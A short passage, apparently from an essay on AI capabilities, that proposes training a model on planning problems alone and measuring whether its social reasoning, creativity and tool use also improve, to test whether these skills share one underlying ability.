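Predictions would show how far success carries over, but not whether it comes from one underlying ability or several separate ones. To test that, researchers could train a model further on planning problems alone, then measure its social reasoning, creativity and tool use. All four skills should improve if they share one underlying ability. If they are separate, only planning and any tool use that depends on it should improve. Developers are well placed to run this experiment because they already buy specialised training data for one skill after another and could measure how each purchase affects the other skills.
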